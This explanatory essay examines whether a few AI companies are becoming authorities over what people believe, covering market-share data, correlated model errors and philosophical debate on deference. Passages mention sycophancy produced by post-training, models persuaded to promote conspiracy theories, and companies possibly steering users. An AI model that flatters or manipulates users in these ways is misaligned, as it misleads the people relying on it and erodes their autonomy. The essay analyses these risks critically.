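# AI Companies as Authorities on What People Believe, and What This Means for Human Autonomy

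## What is the worry about AI companies and human thought?

AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are conversational products that answer questions, give advice and increasingly carry out tasks for their users. An assistant's owner, meaning the company that trains or runs it and the people who control that company, can change how it behaves. As people turn to assistants for facts and decisions, a number of writers have begun to worry that a few owners will gain power over what people believe, and that users will lose the habit of thinking without an assistant, and perhaps the ability to do so. A pope and some of the people who run these companies share these worries.

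### One day's questions

Suppose a teacher named Ruth asks her AI assistant about numbness in two fingers. It says the cause is probably a squeezed nerve, suggests she stop leaning on her elbow, and advises her to see a doctor if she notices spreading weakness. How freely an assistant discusses symptoms, and how soon it sends people to a clinic, depends on how the company that owns it trained it, and companies' assistants differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on AI risks, describes an evaluation of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on questions related to suicide. All three reliably refused the most dangerous requests and answered the safest factual ones, but they differed on requests in between, such as whether to directly answer a question about buying a firearm.

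Ruth tells an AI assistant about a quarrel with her sister, giving only her own side. The assistant can take her side or ask what her sister would say. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told an interviewer in September 2025 that he loses sleep over "very small decisions" about a model's behaviour that probably touch hundreds of millions of people. According to Fortune (2025), these decisions include when the model refuses, how it frames an answer, and when it pushes back or lets something pass.

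When Ruth asks an AI assistant what is behind a rail strike, it searches the web, reads some pages and writes three paragraphs. *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) points out that the text a model learned from is separate from the text it looks up, and that each depends on which sources the company can reach. A newspaper that charges for access, or that blocks the programs AI companies use to collect pages, may be missing from the answer, and Ruth will not notice.

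Then she needs a washing machine, and she orders the model the assistant suggests from the shop it names. The company that owns the assistant again decides whether such advice favours cheap machines, durable ones, or ones whose sellers pay to be mentioned.

All four answers may be good ones. But Ruth cannot tell from reading them which choices went into them.

### What the terms mean

An *epistemic authority* ("epistemic" means "to do with knowledge") is a source whose word people accept as a reason to believe something without checking it themselves. Ruth's pharmacist and a railway timetable are both examples. Everyone relies on such sources. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google and its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, starts from the observation that no one has the time or capacity to master every subject. Trusting an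 assistant is therefore not a fault in itself, though philosophers disagree about what a source must do to earn that trust.

*Autonomy* is the ability to form one's own beliefs and values and to act on them, including with help that one can question and refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides it into authenticity (one's values and motives are really one's own, not the result of manipulation or deception) and agency (one has the opportunity, ability and freedom to act on one's choices), both of which rest on competence. This division helps distinguish different harms. A hidden sponsor behind the washing machine would damage Ruth's authenticity but not her competence. She could also lose competence by forgetting how to judge a news story, even if every summary she received were honest. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of autonomy for people's dealings with AI, which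 is partly why they find the effects hard to measure.

An AI assistant *mediates* when it comes between a person and the sources, people or options they would otherwise meet directly. Mediation is much older than AI. Caulfield (2026), in *AI as "fuzzy disintermediation"*, describes how official health guidance used to pass from the agency to a professional bulletin, then to a doctor or a news report, and then to someone who told a friend.

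*Deference* means adopting the assistant's answer in place of one's own judgement. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) closely describes this as endorsing a claim primarily because an AI system endorsed it. The paper's simplest example is taking an AI's advice about which shop to use. It distinguishes this from working through reasons and comparisons that the system provides. The same text can lead a user to do either, depending on how they use it.

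*Dependence* is difficulty functioning or deciding without an assistant, whether or not it amounts to addiction. Dependence and deference can each occur without the other. A programmer might check every line an assistant produces and still be unable to finish a day's work without it, while someone else might accept its film recommendations without question but hardly miss them if they stopped.

### How an assistant produces an answer

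Every assistant uses a model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, to each fragment of a word). The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. An owner influences the answers mostly by changing those probabilities or the text that goes in.

The probabilities come first from pre-training. Developers collect a very large amount of text, much of it from the internet, filter out duplicates and material they consider harmful, and adjust the model over weeks or months until it predicts the text well. The resulting model encodes a great deal of information about many subjects, but it has no consistent way of answering questions.

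Post-training shapes how the model answers. Developers show the model examples of good answers. They also let it produce its own answers and reward the ones that human raters prefer, which makes similar answers more likely. For mathematics and code, they can reward answers that an automatic check finds correct. Several companies guide this work with a written description of how they want a model to behave. Post-training is largely responsible for the degree of caution in Ruth's advice to see a doctor only if the weakness spreads.

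When Ruth asks her question, the software places a system prompt ahead of it. This is a set of instructions from the operator that users usually do not see and that the operator can change without retraining the model. If the question calls for recent facts, the software runs a search and adds the results to the same text, which is called retrieval. It may also add notes from earlier conversations, such as that Ruth is a teacher and has little money. Filters may block some inputs or outputs. The assistant is therefore different from the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is the system around it, with its chat window, web access and content controls.

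No one at the company writes Ruth's answer. Owners set the model's tendencies, but imperfectly, because developers cannot always predict what behaviour their training will produce. An odd slant in an answer may be policy or an accident, and the two look the same from outside.

### What changes from a search page

The companies that own search engines already steer what people read by ordering the results. But a results page shows several named sources, which often disagree, and leaves the reader to put them together. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, argue that AI systems may combine searching, filtering, synthesis and presentation in a single interface. They argue that this weakens source monitoring, the ability to keep track of who said something and how they came to know it, which people need in order to discount unreliable sources. *Epistemological Fault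 Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that readers become passive when an answer arrives finished, with no sign of uncertainty or conflict.

Caulfield points out that people who searched for the recommended intake of fibre seldom went on to the site of the agency that issued the recommendation, because it wasn't worth the trouble. Moving from search to assistants therefore loses less than it would if most people had carefully compared sources. Still, the results page showed even people who made little effort that other answers existed. An assistant can do this too, by citing sources and reporting disagreement, if its owner builds it to.

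The other two differences have no real counterpart in search. An assistant converses, so when Ruth doubts an answer, it can address her specific doubt. It also tailors its answers to the person. Marchal and colleagues expect future systems to remember a user's history and preferences over long periods and to begin anticipating needs before the user states them. That would make them more helpful but also harder to inspect. Critics can point to a newspaper's slant because every reader sees the same text. Two people who ask the same assistant the same question may get different answers and never compare them.

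### Where the worry came from

The oldest part of the worry is about people handing over judgement to machines, whoever owns them. Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist behind the 1960s program ELIZA, which held typed conversations in the style of a psychotherapist, published *Computer Power and Human Reason* in 1976. According to Just Tech's summary, the book's main distinction is between deciding, which is computation that a programmer can eventually write down, and choosing, which takes judgement and so involves non-mathematical things such as emotion. Weizenbaum held that computers would always lack compassion and wisdom, so people should never let them make important decisions. *The Limits of Computation*, a scholarly article on his thought, also quotes his complaint that computers had "merely reinforced and amplified" older pressures towards a mechanical image of human beings. The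 present worry doesn't depend on his premise that machines will always lack certain qualities, because an assistant with excellent judgement would attract more deference than a foolish one.

Search and social media added a concern about the owner's motive. Most of these services are free to use and funded by advertising, so their income grows with the time and attention people give them. This is called the attention economy. In 2017, Liesl Yearsley applied this concern to conversational AI in MIT Technology Review's *We Need to Talk About the Power of AI to Manipulate Humans*. From 2007 to 2014 she had run Cognea, whose platform developers used to build virtual agents such as bankers and fitness coaches. She wrote that users talked to these agents for longer than to human staff doing the same job, and volunteered secrets and even passwords. By her account, the company could double sales or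 lengthen sessions from a few seconds to an hour or more a day. She predicted that firms would compete to make users think "I want pizza delivered" even when the AI could buy vegetables for a cheaper, healthier meal. Her essay is a founder's recollection, with no data or comparison group, so the figures deserve caution, but the programs she described were far simpler than today's.

More recent writers have turned from the individual customer to the public. Wihbey (2024), in *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy*, argues that AI systems may come to influence what whole societies consider true and worth attention. Because the systems learn from records of the past, he fears that public knowledge could become fixed around their output and miss what people have not yet said. In January 2026 Pope Leo XIV warned against a "naively uncritical reliance" on AI as an all-knowing friend and an oracle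 of all advice, as the US Conference of Catholic Bishops reported in *Let communication be conducted by real human beings, not AI, pope says* (2026). That same month Rosenberg (2026), a virtual-reality pioneer, asked who is steering when an AI agent advises someone: the user, the agent, the company that deployed it, or a sponsor paying for influence. He was forecasting, mostly about wearable devices, and documented no cases.

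### The worry as five claims

People usually raise these concerns together, which makes them hard to test. They amount to five claims, any of which could be true while the others are false.

1. *A few companies supply most of the answers.* This is a claim about markets, and it would fail if, say, most people moved to models that anyone can download and run.
2. *People defer to the answers.* It would be false if users treated an assistant like a stranger's tip, as something to look into.
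3. *Owners can shape the answers.* Training and system prompts give them the means in outline. How precise those means are, and whether owners have used them for their own ends, are further questions.
4. *The shaping works on people.* Slanted answers matter little if nobody's beliefs or choices change.
5. *People cannot easily leave.* Habit, stored memories, lost skills or a lack of alternatives might hold them.

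In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, and simply instructing them to provide only accurate information made them much less able to mislead people. So whoever writes a model's instructions has some influence over what people believe, at least in a single conversation with people who are unsure.

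Each claim alone describes something societies live with. A dominant water company does not shape its customers' opinions. Patients defer to doctors, but there are many doctors with different biases, and patients can get a second opinion. A newspaper with a heavy slant loses readers who dislike it. The combination is worse because each of these situations has a safeguard that one of the other claims removes. If an assistant with 200 million users leans slightly to one side of a question, and that lean changes one mind in 200, it moves a million people in the same direction. If those users were spread across thousands of advisers with different leanings, most of the shifts would cancel out. If users also stop checking answers and cannot easily switch assistants, few ways remain to discover the error.

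All five claims are also less likely to be true together than any one of them is alone. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all five being true would be about 33 per cent. They are surely not independent (someone who has stopped checking answers is also less likely to look for another source), so the true figure would be between 33 and 80 per cent. Anyone who argues for the full worry needs evidence for every claim, and even that would not be enough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power does not by itself establish a catastrophe, and that a case for one has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

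An anonymous expert, one of 272 polled for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described most of the worry in a comment. In this expert's scenario, people hand more and more decisions to the same tools, owned by the top two AI companies. Their ability to think critically declines, and the owners' influence grows. This is one expert's view, not a finding of the panel. Nobody in the scenario intends harm, since the AI has no aims of its own and the owners are only selling a product that people like.

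An AI company could deliberately manipulate what its users think. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, discusses this risk in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026. He ranks AI companies below several kinds of government among those who might misuse AI to seize power, but grants that they could "brainwash their massive consumer user base". He also describes how "normal business incentives and nominally consensual transactions" could leave people "addicted" to AI or letting it direct their every move. This could start in post-training. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, training on their preferences produces sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree at the expense of accuracy, even if no one at the company chose it. Yearsley likewise thought that the capital markets, rather than bad intentions, pushed the large technology firms of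 her day towards traffic, consumption and addiction.

AI companies can also gain authority without anyone planning it. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) describes institutions that people believe because of their market position or infrastructure rather than their reliability, and gives the example of a monopoly that locks users into software they cannot examine. People may come to trust an assistant in the same way if it is installed on every phone and they ask it by default. Writers on "gradual disempowerment" extend the idea from individuals to whole institutions. A scrupulous owner would not remove the problem, because companies change owners and leaders, and a new owner would inherit users who had already stopped checking the assistant's answers.

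## How few companies supply the answers people get from AI?

Three companies account for most of the measured use of AI assistants. The app-tracking firm Sensor Tower estimates that in May 2026 OpenAI's ChatGPT had 46.4 per cent of monthly users, Google's Gemini 27.7 per cent and Anthropic's Claude 10.3 per cent, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT's market share decline marks AI's shift from models to distribution*. 金融界's *ChatGPT全球市占率首度跌破50%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same estimates, gives the user numbers as 1.1 billion, 662 million and 245 million, and puts every other assistant below 5 per cent.

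These are shares of a total of about 2.4 billion monthly users, reached by adding together the users of each assistant. The total overstates the number of people, because someone who uses ChatGPT at work and Gemini on her phone is counted twice. Someone who opens an assistant once a month also counts the same as someone who opens one every hour.

Newer figures count website visits or sessions instead. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), compiled by a marketing agency, uses estimates of website visits in October 2026 from the analytics firm Similarweb. ChatGPT had 56.6 per cent of visits to the seven largest assistants, Gemini 24.7 and Claude 11.7. But website visits leave out mobile apps, which account for about 83 per cent of use according to Graphite's *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*. Graphite, another marketing agency, prefers to count sessions, meaning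 separate periods of use on a website or in an app. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports Graphite's estimate that ChatGPT had over 81 per cent of sessions across six assistants in September 2026, and that no rival reached 10 per cent.

ChatGPT's share of sessions is much larger than its share of users, partly because its users come back more often. In January 2026 they averaged over 100 mobile sessions, compared with about 50 for Gemini users, according to The Decoder's *New Top 100 AI list shows a maturing market where ChatGPT leads*. The number of questions people ask would be a better guide to whose answers they read, but Graphite could find no reliable data on it.

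### How concentrated is the market?

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all the companies' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and three equal companies score 3,333. For Sensor Tower's figures the three leaders contribute

46.4² + 27.7² + 10.3² = 2,153 + 767 + 106 = 3,026.

The other 15.6 per cent of the market adds at most about 75, since no assistant in it reaches 5 per cent. The index is therefore between 3,026 and about 3,100.

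| What is counted | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Index | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users, May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | 3,026 to 3,100 | EMARKETER |
| Website visits, October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% | about 3,970 | Momentic |
| Web and app sessions, September 2026 | over 81% | under 10% | under 10% | over 6,600 | EconoTimes |

The US antitrust authorities' 2023 Merger Guidelines call a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800, down from 2,500 in the 2010 guidelines. *FTC and DOJ Affirm Commitment to Biden Era Merger Guidelines*, a note by the law firm Vedder, explains that the Trump administration kept the 2023 version. The market for assistants is well above both thresholds on every measure in the table. The authorities use the threshold to decide which mergers to examine closely, so a high score doesn't mean that a company has broken any law.

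The market used to be much more concentrated. In May 2025 ChatGPT had 79 per cent of website visits, and Momentic's market-share figures for that month give a concentration index of about 6,350. By April 2026 the index had fallen to about 3,840. It has since risen slightly, because ChatGPT regained some share and Gemini lost some while Claude grew.

Market shares also differ from the worldwide figures in individual countries. ChatGPT has 68.2 per cent of visits in the United Kingdom, but Gemini is narrowly ahead in Italy. The Decoder describes three separate markets, including China, where local assistants such as Doubao and Kimi dominate, and Russia, which DeepSeek, GigaChat and Alice share. So there are more suppliers worldwide than any one person is likely to come across.

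### Answers outside the chat window

All these figures leave out AI answers that appear inside other products. Google puts AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, on nearly four in ten US searches, according to a Similarweb estimate in The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*. EMARKETER lists many other products with built-in assistants: Gemini is in Gmail, Docs, Android phones and Chrome; Microsoft's Copilot is in Windows and Microsoft's office software; and Meta AI is in Facebook, Instagram and Messenger. Ruth, the teacher from the earlier examples, could read several AI answers in a day without opening a separate assistant.

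Counting these would make ChatGPT look less dominant, but the market would still look highly concentrated, because the companies that own the search engines, phones and office software are mostly large AI companies already. Graphite tried a wider definition, adding searches to the questions people ask assistants, and estimated that in late 2025 Google had 71 per cent of the worldwide total and ChatGPT 20 per cent. Those two shares alone give an index above 5,400, which is three times the US threshold. The index for assistants alone is higher, at more than 7,900, because Graphite's count of sessions for the same months gave ChatGPT 89 per cent. The wider estimate is only a rough guide, since many of the searches it includes still returned only links.

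Counting brands can also overstate the number of suppliers. Microsoft built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models, so a person who switches from ChatGPT to Copilot may still get answers from much the same model, with different instructions and a different search system.

People still have sources other than assistants. The Next Web reports that 95 per cent of ChatGPT users also use Google, and Graphite found no fall in search engine use. But some of the sites that assistants draw on are losing readers. DataEthics' *The Concentration of Knowledge*, an opinion piece, says that sundhed.dk, a Danish public health site written by doctors and researchers, went from 1.5 million visitors a month to 1 million after assistants became popular, though it doesn't show that assistants caused the drop. Public money pays for sundhed.dk, but a site that depends on advertising might close after such a fall, and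 people would then have one fewer place to check an assistant's answer.

### Why a few companies lead, and who controls them

Training a leading model is very expensive, but the same model can serve hundreds of millions of people, so a company with many users can spend less per user on training than a newcomer can. Users also tend to stay with an assistant that has stored information about them. If Ruth's assistant has notes on her budget, her pupils and her quarrel with her sister, she would have to explain all this again to a new one unless she could transfer the notes.

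Distribution helps too, since people often use whatever is already on their phone or computer. Gemini's share of website visits went from 5.6 per cent in February 2025 to 28.6 per cent in June 2026, while Google was building it into its other products. But Microsoft's experience suggests that a default position isn't enough. According to Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), the consumer Copilot app lost 84 per cent of its daily US users between March and July 2026, even though Microsoft supplies the software on a great many of the world's computers. (Most use of Copilot takes place inside Windows and the office programs, which these figures don't cover.)

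The index does not account for who runs each company, and in some of them a few people have the final say. According to Fortune's description of Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, a trust can elect most of the board. The seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on almost everything else. They lose this control only if the number of them in that company stays below three for 90 days. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which has owned xAI, the maker of the assistant Grok, since February 2026.

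Founders with this much control can refuse investors who want to earn more by steering users, but they are also hard to stop if they want to steer users themselves. Anthropic's trust is some check on this because its trustees cannot directly hold the company's stock, although the filing allows the trust's powers to be amended. This matters for Ruth because a change of mind among a handful of people could alter the answers that hundreds of millions receive.

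### Does competition punish a slanted answer?

A natural reply is that an owner who slants its AI's answers will lose users to a rival. People do switch, and no owner can take its users for granted. Apptopia found that Claude's share of daily US app users rose from 1.3 per cent in December 2025 to 16.6 per cent in July 2026, then slipped to 14.4 per cent in August. *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) gives earlier Apptopia figures, in which ChatGPT's share of app use fell from 69.1 to 45.3 per cent in a year.

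It is less clear that people leave because an assistant's answers are slanted. These figures tend to change after something that users can see. Claude's website visits rose 24 per cent in October 2026, just after Anthropic had released three new models, though Momentic warns that the data don't show whether any of them caused the rise. Downloads of Grok rose 16.6 per cent in the month xAI released a new version. People can notice that an assistant is faster, cheaper or better at writing code much more easily than they can notice that its advice favours one manufacturer's washing machines.

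Economists call a product or service a credence good when buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it, such as a car repair that may not have been necessary. Much of an assistant's advice is like this. If Ruth's new washing machine works, she will be satisfied and never learn that a cheaper one would have done as well.

Losing users could be a weak punishment for slant. Suppose an assistant has 100 million users, one in 100 discovers a slant within a year, and half of those leave. The owner loses 500,000 users, or half of one per cent. If the slant raises income from each remaining user by just over half of one per cent, the owner's total income still rises. The loss could be much larger if a journalist or a competitor tests the assistant and publishes the result, because millions of users may then find out at once. Competition can therefore discourage slant if outsiders can test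 for it, which is harder when an assistant gives each user a different answer. But competition gives no protection where users like the slant, since an assistant that takes Ruth's side against her sister may gain users by doing so.

People who use several AI assistants can compare their answers. Nolan reports that one in five users of AI apps uses more than one, and The Decoder reports that about 20 per cent of weekly ChatGPT web users also use Gemini in a given week. By these measures, about four in five users have no second assistant to compare with. Companies are more likely to use several models. In a survey of 100 chief information officers, 81 per cent said their firm used three or more families of models.

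Open-weight models are another kind of competition. Their developers publish the trained numbers that make up the model, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. The original developer cannot change a downloaded copy, and a researcher can put the same question to it a thousand times. As of December 2026, the best of these models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the leading closed ones. That gap matters a lot to a programmer with a hard problem, but probably not to someone asking about a numb finger or a broken washing machine. So far, few people seem to choose open-weight models. DeepSeek, which publishes its models, had 3.5 per cent of website visits in October, and those visitors were using the company's hosted assistant, not a copy they controlled.

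Prices are falling as well. OpenAI launched its GPT-6.1 Terra model in October 2026 at $1 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $5 per million of output. Anthropic charges a tenth of those prices for Claude Haiku 5.5. A small company can now rent a good model and offer its own assistant without training anything. The assistant has its own brand and instructions, but it keeps the tendencies the model acquired in training.

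Even analysts who expect competition to last don't expect many suppliers. A vice-president at Apptopia told Nolan that the market could end up like video streaming, with a few major companies and some niche ones.

### Similar answers from different companies

Ten companies with equal market shares could still give everyone the same wrong answer. Whether they do depends on correlated error, the tendency of people or systems to be wrong about the same things at the same time.

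Suppose Ruth asks three advisers a yes-or-no question and goes with the majority. Each adviser is right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time. If the three always give the same answer, she gains nothing by asking more than one. The table also shows an intermediate case, in which the advisers share a single answer on half of all questions and err independently on the rest.

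| The three advisers' errors | Majority right | All three wrong | Right when all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 89.6% | 0.8% | 98.5% |
| Shared on half of questions | 84.8% | 10.4% | 86.3% |
| Identical | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The last column could mislead her because three matching answers feel like strong evidence. They would be if the advisers were independent, but when advisers share some of their errors, three matching answers are only a little better than one adviser's word.

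Real models are somewhere in between. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, they did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice. Models from the same company shared more of their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that pattern continues, assistants will make fewer mistakes as they improve, but a larger share of the remaining mistakes will be common to all of them.

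Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and people would cluster on them too. Errors in the answer key can also make models appear to share a mistake. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong. On one of them, every model chose the same wrong answer. The paper traces some of this agreement to flaws in the test.

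*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared models from different companies on 46 very hard science questions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got six of them wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model shared a wrong answer, each tended to repeat it across many runs, so a user who asked again would have got no sign that it was wrong. But the sample is small, and at least one of the comparisons with chance was not statistically significant.

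Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared judgements could affect job applicants. Up to 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have got no interview at any of the 20 firms. With the models, about 20 per cent got none. Some of these applicants may have been poor candidates whom firms would rightly reject, so not all of the gap is due to error. But an applicant whom the models misjudge has little to gain by applying elsewhere.

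Questions without a single right answer are harder to study. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and found that models from different companies often gave strikingly similar responses, sometimes sharing whole phrases. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that the study compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated ones, which are bound to differ more. As a fairer baseline, it used pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, and 20 to 32 per cent of these pairs met the original study's threshold for "similar". The original study's pairs met it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained. Nobody had collected human answers to the same requests, which would show how much similarity is normal.

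When 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were each asked 50 times for a metaphor about time, 80.5 per cent of the 750 responses compared time to a river. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested, and changing the prompt made the responses more diverse. In an earlier study, 43 open-weight models were given a nearly identical request, and 90.2 per cent of their responses compared time to a river. So on this question, at least, a user who left these three companies for an open model would not have found more variety.

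*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) summarises work by Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' responses to standard tests of creativity were much more like one another than people's responses were. The paper suggests that this is because companies use similar designs, train the models on the same task of predicting the next word, and refine them with overlapping methods.

Readers may not notice when different assistants give similar answers. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared 18 models on 279 questions and found that their answers tended to be similar in meaning but different in wording. Someone who asks two assistants about a rail strike may therefore mistake two wordings of the same account for two opinions.

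Similarity between models makes it easier to notice when a single owner slants its model's answers. If most assistants say roughly the same thing about the rail strike and one leaves out the union's case, anyone who compares them can see which one differs. Having several companies helps much less against a mistake that all their models make, because a user who doubts the answer and tries a rival will get the same wrong answer.

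## When is it reasonable to take an AI's word?

It may be reasonable to believe an assistant's answer even without a good way to check it. Most people can't easily check what their doctors tell them either, and philosophers have long argued about when such trust is reasonable. They mostly had human experts in mind, but their arguments also help to show when it is sensible to defer to an assistant.

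### The case for deferring

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists things he believes without having the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He could look into a few of them, but he doesn't have time to check them all. He argues that such beliefs can still be reasonable. Suppose Ruth's doctor tells her that she has a pinched nerve. She can reasonably believe him if she has good reasons to think that he has good reasons for saying so. Her reasons are about the doctor (his training, what other doctors think of him) and not about the nerve, and she might not understand his reasons if she heard them.

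Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics experiment whose report had 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 combined working years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. If knowing something required having all the evidence for it, no single person would know what the experiment found. Hardwig concludes that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". Anyone who tried to work everything out alone would end up with cruder, less reliable beliefs.

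He does allow a layperson to refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Fellow experts need to worry less about motives, because they can test a biased colleague's arguments. Ruth usually can't test them, so she has to consider who benefits from what she is told.

The philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test for authority over what people do. Normally, someone has authority over Ruth if she is more likely to do what she already has reason to do by following their directions than by working it out herself. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, applies the test to belief. Ruth should accept a source's view if she judges, as conscientiously as she can, that doing so is more likely to lead her to the truth than working it out herself. Zagzebski accepts that a satellite navigation system can be an authority, so the source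 needn't be a person.

On Zagzebski's account, the authority's view replaces Ruth's own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. Zagzebski calls this pre-emption. Drivers treat a red light this way when they stop without weighing the law against their hurry.

Raz defended pre-emption by its results, and a calculation shows why. Suppose Ruth is right on 70 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions and an assistant is right on 95 per cent, and that their errors are independent. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is right:

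- The assistant is right and Ruth is wrong: 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285.
- Ruth is right and the assistant is wrong: 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035.

Ruth and the assistant therefore disagree on 32 per cent of questions, and the assistant is right in 0.285 ÷ 0.32 = 89 per cent of those disagreements. If Ruth always follows it, she is right 95 per cent of the time. If she compromises by overruling it in half of their disagreements, chosen at random, she is right only 82.5 per cent of the time.

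### Adviser or authority?

Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, thinks that this argument proves less than it seems to. Ruth could always follow a source without setting her own reasons aside, if she finds that the source's word outweighs them every time. She could also do better by following the source except when she is certain it is wrong. Suppose Ruth is sure of her own answer on one question in five, and is right on 99 per cent of those. If she relies on the assistant for the rest, and it is right on 95 per cent of them, she is right on 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 95.8 per cent of all questions. The gain is small, and it disappears if she is often sure of things that are false.

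Lackey's other objections are about what happens when an authority is wrong. She imagines a churchgoer whose pastor teaches that women are morally inferior to men. If the pastor's word has replaced all her other evidence on the subject, she has no way to recognise that the teaching is outrageous. Zagzebski replies that an absurd instruction can show that someone is not an authority, as when a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour. But Lackey points out that to notice the absurdity, the patient must weigh the instruction against what she already knows, and pre-emption was supposed to replace that weighing. If the churchgoer eventually rejects her pastor, she may also have little other evidence to rely on, because she saw no need to gather her own.

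Lackey would therefore treat every expert as an adviser, whose word is evidence to weigh with the rest. Jurors do this when they hear expert witnesses for both sides. A good adviser must be reliable and able to explain and answer questions. Lackey gives the example of a cancer specialist who tells a patient his diagnosis on the word of a trusted colleague, without having seen the test results. She knows the diagnosis is correct but can't answer his questions about it, so Lackey thinks she should not simply announce it.

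An assistant seems well suited to the role of adviser, since it will explain its answer for as long as Ruth likes. Lackey also suggests that a layperson who can't tell which adviser is more reliable should judge them by how clearly they explain and how attentively they listen. This is a risky way to choose an assistant. Post-training rewards answers that people like, so an assistant can seem clear and attentive while being wrong.

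It is also hard to keep treating a source as an adviser once it has been right many times. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, describes a kind of trust in which people stop asking whether something will do its job. New climbers, for example, practise falling until they stop thinking about the rope. Nguyen considers this attitude necessary because nobody has the attention to keep questioning everything they rely on, but it lets the trusted thing directly affect what a person thinks and does. He and his spouse buy whatever is on the shopping list they share in a Google document, so Google could change what they buy by adding or deleting an item. Ruth might weigh each of an assistant's answers at first, then stop after a few hundred good ones without deciding to.

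### Can a language model be an authority at all?

Some philosophers and scientists think the case for deference fails for language models, however often they are right. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language replaces checking, so that readers feel they know something without having judged it. The paper argues that the way a model picks each next word doesn't distinguish true continuations from false ones. A larger model estimates word probabilities better but uses the same procedure. The paper also holds that adding a search tool makes such a system more convincing but not more knowledgeable.

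*Experts or Authorities?* (Ferrario, Termine and Facchini, 2024) also denies that high accuracy makes an AI system an expert. It does allow AI a weak form of authority in certain contexts, according to a summary by the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine (*New Publication*). *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) accepts that models can be reliable, but argues that they only pass on information whose basis people established earlier. It distinguishes between getting a belief from a reliable source and understanding why the belief is true.

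The reply is that Raz's test concerns results. A thermometer has no beliefs and doesn't understand heat, but reading it is a better way to learn the temperature than guessing. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) argue that AI can be a source of epistemic authority whether or not it is an expert, and that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. By Raz's test, the assistant in the calculation is an authority for Ruth on those questions, however it arrives at its answers.

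The reply is right about what counts as a good reason to believe. There is also more checking than the argument from epistemia implies. Developers already use automatic checks to train models in mathematics and code, and some assistants run calculations or write proofs for another program to verify. A proof that passes is correct no matter what wrote it. Hardwig holds that a sound chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. An assistant's accurate report of a medical trial meets this condition, because the chain ends with the people who ran the trial. If the assistant invents a trial, nobody has the evidence, but Ruth sees the same kind of paragraph in either case.

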